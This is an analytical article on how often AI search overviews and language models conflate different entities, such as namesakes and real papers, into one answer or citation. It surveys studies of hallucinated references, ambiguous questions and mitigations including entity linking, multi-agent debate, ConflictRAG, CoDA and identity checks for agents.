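If 9% of answers are wrong, and a share s of the wrong answers are conflations, then the rate of answers that are wrong because of a conflation is 0.09s. Some values show how much depends on s:

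| Share of errors that are conflations (s) | Rate among all answers (0.09s) | Answers in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45% | 45 |
| 10% | 0.9% | 90 |
| 30% | 2.7% | 270 |
| 100% | 9% | 900 |

Oumi's published results don't include a value for s. Its support checker labels claims by how they relate to the linked text, using terms such as "inferred", "embellishment" and "lie", so a death date taken from another man's article could get the same label as one the model made up.

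The EBU's headline figures don't give s either, because a merged fact could count as a problem of accuracy, of sourcing or of both. Some of the sourcing problems look like conflation, since an answer that credits one outlet's report to another has joined facts about two organisations. The EBU and BBC are particularly concerned about answers that attribute a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it, and their toolkit of assistant failures lists wrongly attributed syndicated material.

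One wrong overview described in the New York Times article dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. Google had linked to a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so the model may have repeated a mistake in its source. Another overview said there were no credible reports that the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, above a link to a news story about his death. A third linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which includes Yo-Yo Ma, but said there was no record of him there. None of the three clearly merges two entities. This is weak evidence, since reporters choose examples for their clarity, but it is a reason not to assume that s is close to 100%.

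Cheang and colleagues came closer to measuring the rate when they tested small models. About 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors depended on what it had learned about a name. But some of those errors mixed up facts about one person, and the model had no search tool, so there is no good reason to use 16% in the formula for AI Overviews.

The 9% figure is not a true upper limit either, because Oumi graded only the fact each question asked for. If someone asked which medal the swimmer Dick Hanley won, and the overview named the right medal but added the coach's date of death, the answer would count as correct. The formula covers only conflations that make the requested fact wrong, and overviews usually contain several other facts.

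### References made of parts of real papers

References in scientific papers are easier to study. A reference gives a paper's authors, title, journal, year and usually a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the paper online. Databases record the correct details, so a checker can find out whether a reference pairs a real title with the wrong author. This lets researchers count conflated references, in which a language model has combined details of different papers.

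*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, describes one such case. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a dental journal had cited him for a paper he didn't recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave *Nature* as the journal and a DOI that didn't lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors said that a language model had suggested the reference. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a tool for checking references, calls such combinations "Frankenstein" citations.

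Many conflated references also contain invented parts. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes two patterns. In "author bricolage", a model combines surnames from a field into a team that never wrote a paper together. In "title drift", it writes a near-paraphrase of a real title. A reference with both may contain nothing that is exactly true of any paper, so it would be hard to say whether it is a conflation or an invention.

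To see how common each kind is, Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted 100 fabricated references from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. A company called GPTZero had found them by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and they came from 53 of those papers. Ansari gave each reference a main category:

| Main category | References |
|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 |
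| Real and false details combined | 27 |
| A real identifier that belongs to a different paper | 4 |
| Unfilled template, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 |
| Plausible title that doesn't exist | 1 |

Taken at face value, Ansari's main categories imply that 31 of the 100 references include something from a real paper. One cites a real paper on reasoning tests, leaving out two of its authors and adding Kyle Richardson, who didn't write it. But some of the 31 aren't conflations, because the category of combined details also includes references where only the year is wrong. The count could also be too low. Ansari gave each reference a secondary category, and for 29 of them it was a real identifier belonging to a different paper. He often used this category for references he had labelled as wholly invented. If none of the 29 are among the 31, the total would be 60.

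These figures come from one person's judgments, and from references that GPTZero's tool couldn't trace. A reference with a real title and a single wrong author may be easy to trace, so the tool could have missed the most convincing conflations. Ansari also found that one of the references had already appeared in an early version of another paper, so the model may have copied it from its training text.

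A controlled test gives a clearer rate for one kind of mixture. In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental disorders and checked all 176 references (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*). They could find no source for 35 (19.9%). GPT-4o gave a DOI for 33 of these, and 21 of the DOIs belonged to real but unrelated articles. So about 12% of all the references joined a nonexistent paper to a real paper's identifier. Anyone who clicked one of these links would have reached a real article, and could have noticed the mistake only from its title.

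The fabrication rate depended strongly on the topic. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of the references on major depression, which has a huge literature, but 28% of those on binge eating disorder and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder. Of the 141 references to real papers, 64 contained errors, including 21 with mistakes in the author list. Linardon and colleagues didn't record whether the wrong names came from other papers.

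Models that can search the web still make many errors in references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, on 931 papers. Each model received a paper's title and first author (or both authors, if there were two) and had to produce a complete reference. The models filled in 83.6% of the details correctly, but only 50.9% of the references had no errors. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, which suggests that the models relied on memory even when they could search.

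Rao and Callison-Burch distinguish references with an isolated error from those in which the author, title and journal or conference are all wrong. In the second case, the model has probably supplied another paper's details, since the request contained the title and an author. It has described the wrong entity, as in an accurate biography of the wrong Dick Hanley. A mixture is more likely when a paper exists in several versions, because a model can combine the preprint's year with the journal article's volume number, an error most readers would forgive.

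In published papers the rates are far lower, because authors and editors remove some of the errors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They measured the share of references whose titles they couldn't find anywhere and subtracted the pre-ChatGPT rate, which reflects ordinary mistakes and database gaps. By August 2025, the remainder was between 0.21% and 0.39% of references in three of the four collections and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive of working papers mainly for the social sciences and law. The researchers estimate a total of 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025.

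This method can't find a real title with the wrong authors, because the title exists. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) also looked for these errors in computing education papers. One paper cited "Conversing with Copilot", a real paper from 2023, but dated it 2024 and listed three authors who hadn't worked on it. The second author's name seemed to be a garbled version of a well-known researcher's. Most mismatches had more ordinary causes. Of 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the database, 229 were correct in the published paper and wrong only in the publisher's data. Most of the real author errors were omitted names.

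Zhao and colleagues also looked at the authors named in references to papers that don't exist. Many of the names were invented, but the real researchers among them had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those in comparable genuine references. Knowledge overshadowing would predict this, since a prominent author's name appears more often in the training text, beside many similar titles. But this is weak support for the theory, because a model that just guessed well-known names would produce the same pattern.

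### How many questions have more than one subject?

In Lee and colleagues' AmbigDocs test, about a fifth of each model's answers merged different entities. In Chiang and Lee's AmbigBio test, Llama's score fell by 16 points when all the facts had to fit one person. GPT-5 found 48% of the correct answers in DeepAmbigQA when entities shared a name and 71% when they didn't.

None of these figures measures how often the error happens in ordinary use, because the researchers built the tests around shared names. For example, *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) gives GPT-4o a name that several Wikipedia articles share and tells it to write a question that mentions only the name and could fit more than one of the articles. Such a test can show what a model does with an ambiguous question, but not how often people ask one.

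*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) introduced AmbigNQ, a dataset of 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. In the development set, 51% of the questions had more than one. The researchers sorted 100 randomly chosen items by the cause of the ambiguity, and 23% involved uncertainty about which person or thing was meant. One was "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?", which could refer to either of two American football players, Clay Matthews Jr., who had 69.5 sacks, or Clay Matthews III, who had 91.5.

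The 23% apparently applies only to ambiguous questions, though people sometimes read it as the share of all questions that have an ambiguous entity. The percentages in the original table add up to 121%, because an item can have several causes, and the table has no category for clear questions, so all 100 items were apparently ambiguous. If so, about 12% of all questions (0.51 × 0.23) have an ambiguous entity. With only 100 items, the 23% could easily have been anything from 16% to 32%, which would make the share of all questions 8% to 16%.

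Even 12% may be too high for everyday searches, because the workers looked for every possible reading, including some that the person who typed the question would never have thought of. The questions also all had answers in Wikipedia, and many searches don't. *Learning to Answer Ambiguous Questions with Knowledge Graph* (2019) reports a higher figure, about 34% of the questions in two other collections, but this includes questions with an unclear relation as well as those with an unclear entity. It also uses a looser standard, counting a question about "malcolm x" as ambiguous if a database contains books and records with that title.

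Multiplying these numbers does not give a reliable overall rate. If 12% of questions have an ambiguous entity, and models merge the entities in a fifth of their answers, the result is 2.4% of all answers. But Lee and colleagues gave every model passages about several entities with the same name. An ordinary search for Clay Matthews may well return pages about only one player, which leaves the model nothing to merge. The 2.4% figure also leaves out cases like those in Aachen and Munich, where the name in the search was not known to be shared.

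### Are newer models better?

AI Overviews gave wrong answers to 15% of Oumi's questions in October 2025 and 9% in February 2026. Oumi used the same questions and methods both times, so this is good evidence of improvement. ASIS reports a similar improvement for news. In a BBC study from February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems, compared with 37% in the later EBU study.

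The overall error rate can fall without conflations becoming less common. Suppose 10% of the wrong answers in October were conflations. That would be 1.5% of all answers (0.15 × 0.10). If the share had risen to about 17% by February, the rate would still be 1.5% (0.09 × 0.167). Such a shift is quite possible, because better search could remove many inventions and outdated facts while giving the model more pages about similar people. Oumi didn't sort the errors by type, so we can't tell from its results whether this happened.

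The evidence from references is mixed on whether newer models fabricate less. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), which compares ten commercial models, reports that the rate of hallucinated references fell by 33.9% between two generations of OpenAI's models but rose by 8.0% for Anthropic's over the same period. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that the model fabricated 195 of 2,736 references on bone and joint medicine (7.1%). An earlier study found a rate of 7.9% for GPT-4o mini, but it used different questions and settings, so the difference is very weak evidence of improvement.

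The form of the request can matter more than the model. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested several tools on questions about heart disease. None fabricated a reference when asked for up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated 17% of its references, and all the fabricated ones came after the eleventh in a list. A comparison that used short lists for one model and long lists for another could therefore show a trend caused by list length rather than by the models.

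Fabricated references are becoming more common in published papers. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found at least one fabricated reference in 1 of every 2,828 PubMed-indexed papers from 2023, 1 in 458 from 2025, and 1 in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* puts the precision of the automated check at 91%, so false alarms can't explain a tenfold rise. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe's *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports nearly 300 affected papers at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. Denny and colleagues confirmed 3 fabricated references at one computing education conference in 2025 and 17 at the next.

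These counts depend on how many authors use a model to find references and how carefully they check the results, so a rise doesn't show that models are getting worse. A model with half the error rate would still lead to more false references in print if authors used it four times as often. Zhao and colleagues date the steepest rise to mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and suggest that the cause may be tools that search the web and insert references automatically.

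For shared names, the trend is even less clear. GPT-4 merged the entities in AmbigDocs about as often as GPT-3.5 did, and there is little evidence that larger models let common facts overshadow rare ones more often. GPT-5 mostly left namesakes out, but on a different test, whose scores don't measure how often an answer merged them.

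## What reduces it, and at what cost?

Newer models may still merge entities, so researchers have also tried changing the systems around them. For the question about Ruth Calder, a search service could have worked out which woman each page described, labelled the passages accordingly, or compared the finished answer with its sources. These steps all take computing time, and some can themselves attach a fact to the wrong person.

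### Linking names to entities

Entity linking means deciding which real entity a name in a text refers to. A service that did this for every retrieved page could separate the geologist's pages from the finance director's before a model wrote anything. Vollmers, Zahera and colleagues (2025) built a linker for *Contextual Augmentation for Entity Linking using Large Language Models*, and illustrate it with the sentence "Angelina met her partner Brad and her father Jon in AK":

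1. A small language model marks the names: Angelina, Brad, Jon and AK.
2. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, uses the context to expand them to Angelina Jolie, Brad Pitt, Jon Voight and Alaska.
3. The small model chooses a Wikipedia title for each name.
4. The program discards any title that isn't in Wikipedia, because the model sometimes makes one up.

The researchers scored linkers with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a linker misses a name or links it wrongly. In one version of their system, the expansion step raised the average F1 over eight collections of text from 56.2 to 62.0. The gain was much larger on KORE 50, a collection of highly ambiguous names, where F1 rose from 50.0 to 72.7, but F1 fell on two other collections. Another version of the linker scored 70.6 on KORE 50 when the large model did the expansion, and 53.3 when an 8-billion-parameter Llama did it.

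With an average score of 62, many names are still unlinked or wrongly linked. The last step removes invented titles, but not real titles that belong to someone else. Such an error could be worse than no link, because it would explicitly identify two people as one and could lead the writing model to combine their facts. The scores also cover only entities in the reference database, and the two Ruth Calders may well not be in it.

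### Labelling the passages

A service can also attach names to text without consulting an encyclopedia. Lee and Lim (2026) tried this in *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation*, on systems that retrieve single sentences. In their example, two retrieved sentences begin "He won the Academy Award for Best Actor". One came from a passage about Daniel Day-Lewis and the other from one about Tom Hanks, but neither sentence names the actor. Lee and Lim had a model name the main subject of every passage in advance. They then put that name in front of each sentence from the passage before the answering model read it.

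When the retrieved sentences were the same, adding names raised the share of exactly correct answers by 9.2, 9.1 and 5.2 percentage points on three sets of multi-step questions. This is clearer evidence than Jang and colleagues got by rewriting pronouns, because the original documents in their test still contained the names.

Labeling takes one model call per passage, which the service can make before anyone asks a question. *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (2026) describes an index of about 2.1 million passages, for which a 9-billion-parameter model extracted the names with one call per document. The web is far larger and changes constantly, so a search company would pay much more.

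One label per passage isn't enough when the passage discusses several people. In a report on a trial, a sentence about the court reporter could end up under the defendant's name. A name alone also can't distinguish people who share it, since both women's passages would be labeled "Ruth Calder". *With Argus Eyes* (2026) adds short descriptions to names in documents, which would allow a label such as "Ruth Calder, geologist". Before adding a description, a model has to confirm that the text and the Wikipedia paragraph supplying the description are about the same entity. This step is also entity linking, so it carries the same risk of choosing the wrong person.

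### Asking which one the user means

When a question could refer to several people, labelling can't show which one the user means. Asking the user worked very well in Tao and colleagues' test with a simulated user, but it is an unnecessary interruption if the question was already clear.

Based on Su and Cardie's figures, if GPT-4o had asked the user about every question it called ambiguous, it would have interrupted usefully about 462 times and needlessly about 263 times in 1,000 questions.

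*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trains a small program to choose between asking the user a question and answering, while leaving the language model unchanged. The program loses 0.1 points for each question it asks. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. With two equally likely candidates, guessing earns 0.5 points on average, while asking one question that settles the matter earns 0.9. If the program is already 95% sure, it should answer without asking, because that earns 0.95 on average. The simulated user in these tests always replies correctly, but real users may not.

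A clarifying question also doesn't help if the model can't answer afterwards. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) finds that the problem is often missing knowledge, in which case declining to answer is better. Models in that study sometimes invented an ambiguity to explain why their guesses varied. In *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), Tang, Tomov and colleagues estimate which answers a particular model has available, then use that estimate to choose between answering, asking and abstaining. This avoids pointless questions, but a model that knew of only one Dick Hanley presumably wouldn't ask which one the user meant.

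Reasoning models may be better at asking for clarification. In the building task described in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, they asked more readily than other models. A service that can't ask which person the user means can still cover everyone with that name, but its answer will be longer.

### When the passages disagree

Two pages about different people with the same name can seem to contradict each other. A system that always chooses one side will leave out one of the people, but a system that keeps everything will also repeat false claims. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested both problems together in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*.

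The RAMDocs dataset has 500 questions from AmbigDocs. Each question has one to three correct answers, and each answer has one to three supporting documents. For each question, the researchers also included as many as two documents in which they had replaced the correct answer with a plausible false one, and as many as two that were irrelevant or of poor quality. A question comes with 5.5 documents on average. In one example, the documents give Michael Jordan's year of birth as 1963, which is right for the basketball player, 1956, which is right for a professor, and 1998, which is false. A good answer gives 1963 for the player and 1956 for the professor, and leaves out 1998.

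The researchers' method, MADAM-RAG, has copies of one model debate the documents:

1. Each copy reads a single document and answers the question from it.
2. An aggregator, another use of the same model, compares the answers and writes a joint one with an explanation.
3. Each copy reads the joint answer and explanation, then keeps or changes its own answer.
4. The debate ends when no copy changes its answer, or after three rounds.

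A copy that has read only the page about the professor is unlikely to give him the basketball player's birth year, unless it draws on its training. The researchers compared this with ordinary RAG, in which one model reads all the documents at once:

| Model | AmbigDocs, ordinary | AmbigDocs, debate | RAMDocs, ordinary | RAMDocs, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2% | 58.2% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
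| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.2% | 52.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.5% | 63.0% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The debate helped every model, but even the best result on RAMDocs had about two thirds of the answers wrong. Choosing one side worked badly on AmbigDocs, where Astute RAG, an earlier method that groups documents that agree and answers from the most reliable group, scored 15.0% with GPT-4o mini.

These scores don't measure conflation directly. An answer counted as correct if it included all the right answers and none of the false ones, so "Michael Jordan was born in 1963 and 1956" would pass even though it merges two men with the same name. The gains show only that the debate kept more valid answers and rejected more false ones.

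With an average of 5.5 documents, each round takes about 6.5 model calls, so a full three-round debate takes about 20, compared with one for ordinary RAG. The later rounds may not be worth the extra calls for questions about shared names. On RAMDocs, 67.4% of the answers the method listed were correct after one round and 68.6% after three, while the share of valid answers it found fell slightly. More rounds clearly helped on a different test, which included false documents but had only one right answer per question.

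The debate also helps when one namesake is better documented. Wang, Prasad and colleagues took 200 questions with two valid answers, kept one document for the first answer and raised the number for the second from one to three. Ordinary RAG's accuracy fell by up to 8% because the model increasingly left out the first answer. The debate reduced this loss.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team, designed a procedure for *ConflictRAG* that takes less computation. It compares the retrieved passages two at a time, which makes ten pairs for five passages. A small classifier checks 73% of the pairs, and a language model checks the rest. The program then sorts each conflict by type. It favours the most credible source in a factual conflict and the most recent one in a conflict over time, and it presents all views in a conflict of opinion.

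On 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, ConflictRAG answered 65.8% correctly, compared with 46.8% for ordinary RAG and 60.5% for the best rival. GPT-4o graded the answers, and ConflictRAG's format seems to have raised its scores, which fell by 2.2 to 2.5 points when the researchers removed the notes about conflicts. They estimate that ConflictRAG would still lead by at least three points without this advantage. The classifier cut the cost of checking for conflicts from $0.068 to $0.026 per question, but accuracy at spotting them fell from 95.1% to 90.8%.

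None of ConflictRAG's three conflict types covers two people with the same name. If one page says that Dick Hanley died in 1970 and another says 2022, ConflictRAG might treat this as a factual conflict and drop one of the men. Or it might treat 2022 as an update, which would be worse. The researchers didn't test ConflictRAG on RAMDocs or against MADAM-RAG, so the two systems' gains aren't comparable.

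Later work on RAMDocs gives more reasons for caution. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026), a version of MADAM-RAG for Chinese and English documents, beat single-call methods on documents that followed templates but did worse than those methods on more natural text. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026), which includes newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds that judging the retrieved snippets directly tends to discard too much useful evidence, and that locating the conflicts step by step reduces this loss.

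### Subtracting the popular answer

Zhang and colleagues designed CoDA to correct knowledge overshadowing as a model generates text. In one case of overshadowing, a Qwen model answered a question about a famous African researcher in machine learning with Yoshua Bengio.

CoDA first looks for a word that has too little influence. It masks the words in turn and compares the model's probabilities for the full question with those for the masked one. If the likely answers barely change without "African", the model is probably ignoring that condition. CoDA then scores each candidate y:

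score(y) = log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question without "African").

With invented probabilities, and treating each name as one token, the result might be:

| Candidate | Full question | Without "African" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| An African researcher | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.30 |

The model would normally choose Bengio. CoDA instead chooses the African researcher, because the probability of that name depends heavily on the masked word. To keep out nonsense, it excludes candidates with less than 1% of the top candidate's probability. Otherwise, a word whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would be chosen.

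The researchers tested CoDA on Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7b. MemoTrap includes requests for a familiar proverb with an unusual ending. NQ-Swap replaces the usual answer in a passage to test whether a model follows the passage or its memory. The last two rows show results on the researchers' own overshadowing data. "Self-reflection" is a rival method in which the model reviews and revises its own answer.

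| Test | Llama: ordinary | Self-reflection | CoDA | Mistral: ordinary | Self-reflection | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | 28.8% | 34.7% | 41.9% | 31.3% | 36.8% | 42.5% |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5% | 14.2% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 27.7% |
| Overshadowing, time | 41.4% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 39.5% | 42.4% | 61.2% |
| Overshadowing, synthetic | 20.8% | 23.8% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 24.9% | 49.5% |

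The gains are large, but both models date from 2023 and started from low scores. CoDA also works less well as the popular fact becomes more dominant, which is when it is most needed. It can't recover a fact the model never learned, and none of the tests involved people with the same name.

CoDA needs the model's token probabilities, which users of commercial chatbots usually can't get in full. Steering hidden states also requires access that these users usually lack. A developer could use CoDA on its own model, but would have to run the model on both versions of the question for every token of the answer. This roughly doubles the computation, and the search for the masked word adds more.

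### Checking identity before acting

A reader can look up a doubtful biography, but when an agent emails the wrong person, the message has already been sent. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri tested five models as agents on 60 simulated office tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. Each model did every task with each of six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs.

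The agents always chose the right tool, but when they had to act directly, they chose the wrong person, document or event in 26.0% of runs. The rate was 20% in tasks with shared names, such as two people called Alex, and 100% both in tasks that depended on timing and in tasks with no identifiable target, such as a request to delete "the old launch plan" when there were several. Showing the agents a list of candidates made no difference.

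Two of the methods check identity before the agent acts. In principle, the agent gives each candidate a confidence score and acts only if the best score is high enough and far enough ahead of the second. With a minimum score of 0.7 and a minimum lead of 0.2, an agent that scored Alex Chen at 0.80 and Alex Kumar at 0.75 would ask which Alex the user meant instead of sending the email. In the experiment, the researchers approximated this rule with instructions to the model.

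| Method | Correct action | Wrong target | Correct action or justified refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0% | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| List candidates, then act | 74.0% | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Check confidence first | 31.7% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Check identity and record the evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 34.3% |

Both checks eliminated wrong targets, but both had a large downside. Over 300 runs per method, the confidence check prevented 78 wrong actions but completed 127 fewer tasks correctly. It withheld action in 205 runs, although the target was impossible to identify in only 25 of them. The paper reports no unnecessary clarification, but that measure counts only tasks with a single plausible candidate, so it excludes the other 180 runs.

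The comparison exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because the agents without a check weren't allowed to ask questions. Babu and Indukuri also warn that their rates don't show how often deployed agents make this mistake. They rate actions by risk, from reading a file to deleting one, which suggests that a company could run fewer checks by requiring one before an agent sends or deletes something and skipping it when the agent only opens a document.

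### A second pass over the answer

A service can also check an answer after the model has written it. In the CoDA experiments, self-reflection raised scores by only one to six points on the tests in the table. The model had no sources to compare its answer with, so whatever led it to produce a conflation could also lead it to miss the error on review.

Comparing the answer with the retrieved pages should work better. When people share a name, this check would have to work like D-FActScore. Checking a 21-fact biography one fact at a time would take 21 model calls, plus more to group the facts and link each group to a person.

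This kind of check would still miss errors, since the automatic version of D-FActScore was more lenient than human checkers. A strict check would also delete true facts that are missing from the chosen page. The service would have to wait for the whole answer before checking it, whereas chatbots usually display text as the model writes it.

Repairing an answer matters as much as detecting the error in it. Once a checker has removed the audit from the answer about Ruth Calder, the answer no longer explains why she left, which is what the user asked. The service would have to rewrite the answer and ideally check it again.

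### From test sets to search engines

All the gains above come from test sets, mostly with models a year or more behind the best ones. Oumi found that AI Overviews, a deployed product, had improved, but its results don't separate the effect of a new model from that of any added check. In the Munich case, the overview that warned against confusion appeared only after complaints.

Cost is one reason a search company might not run the more elaborate methods on every search. Checking five trillion searches a year at ConflictRAG's $0.026 per question would cost about $130 billion. Google would pay less with its own models, and many searches produce no overview, but even a small fraction of that sum is a lot to spend on one kind of check. A company could apply Babu and Indukuri's idea of ranking actions by risk and reserve the expensive checks for answers that accuse a named person or business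 of wrongdoing, as the Aachen and Munich answers did.
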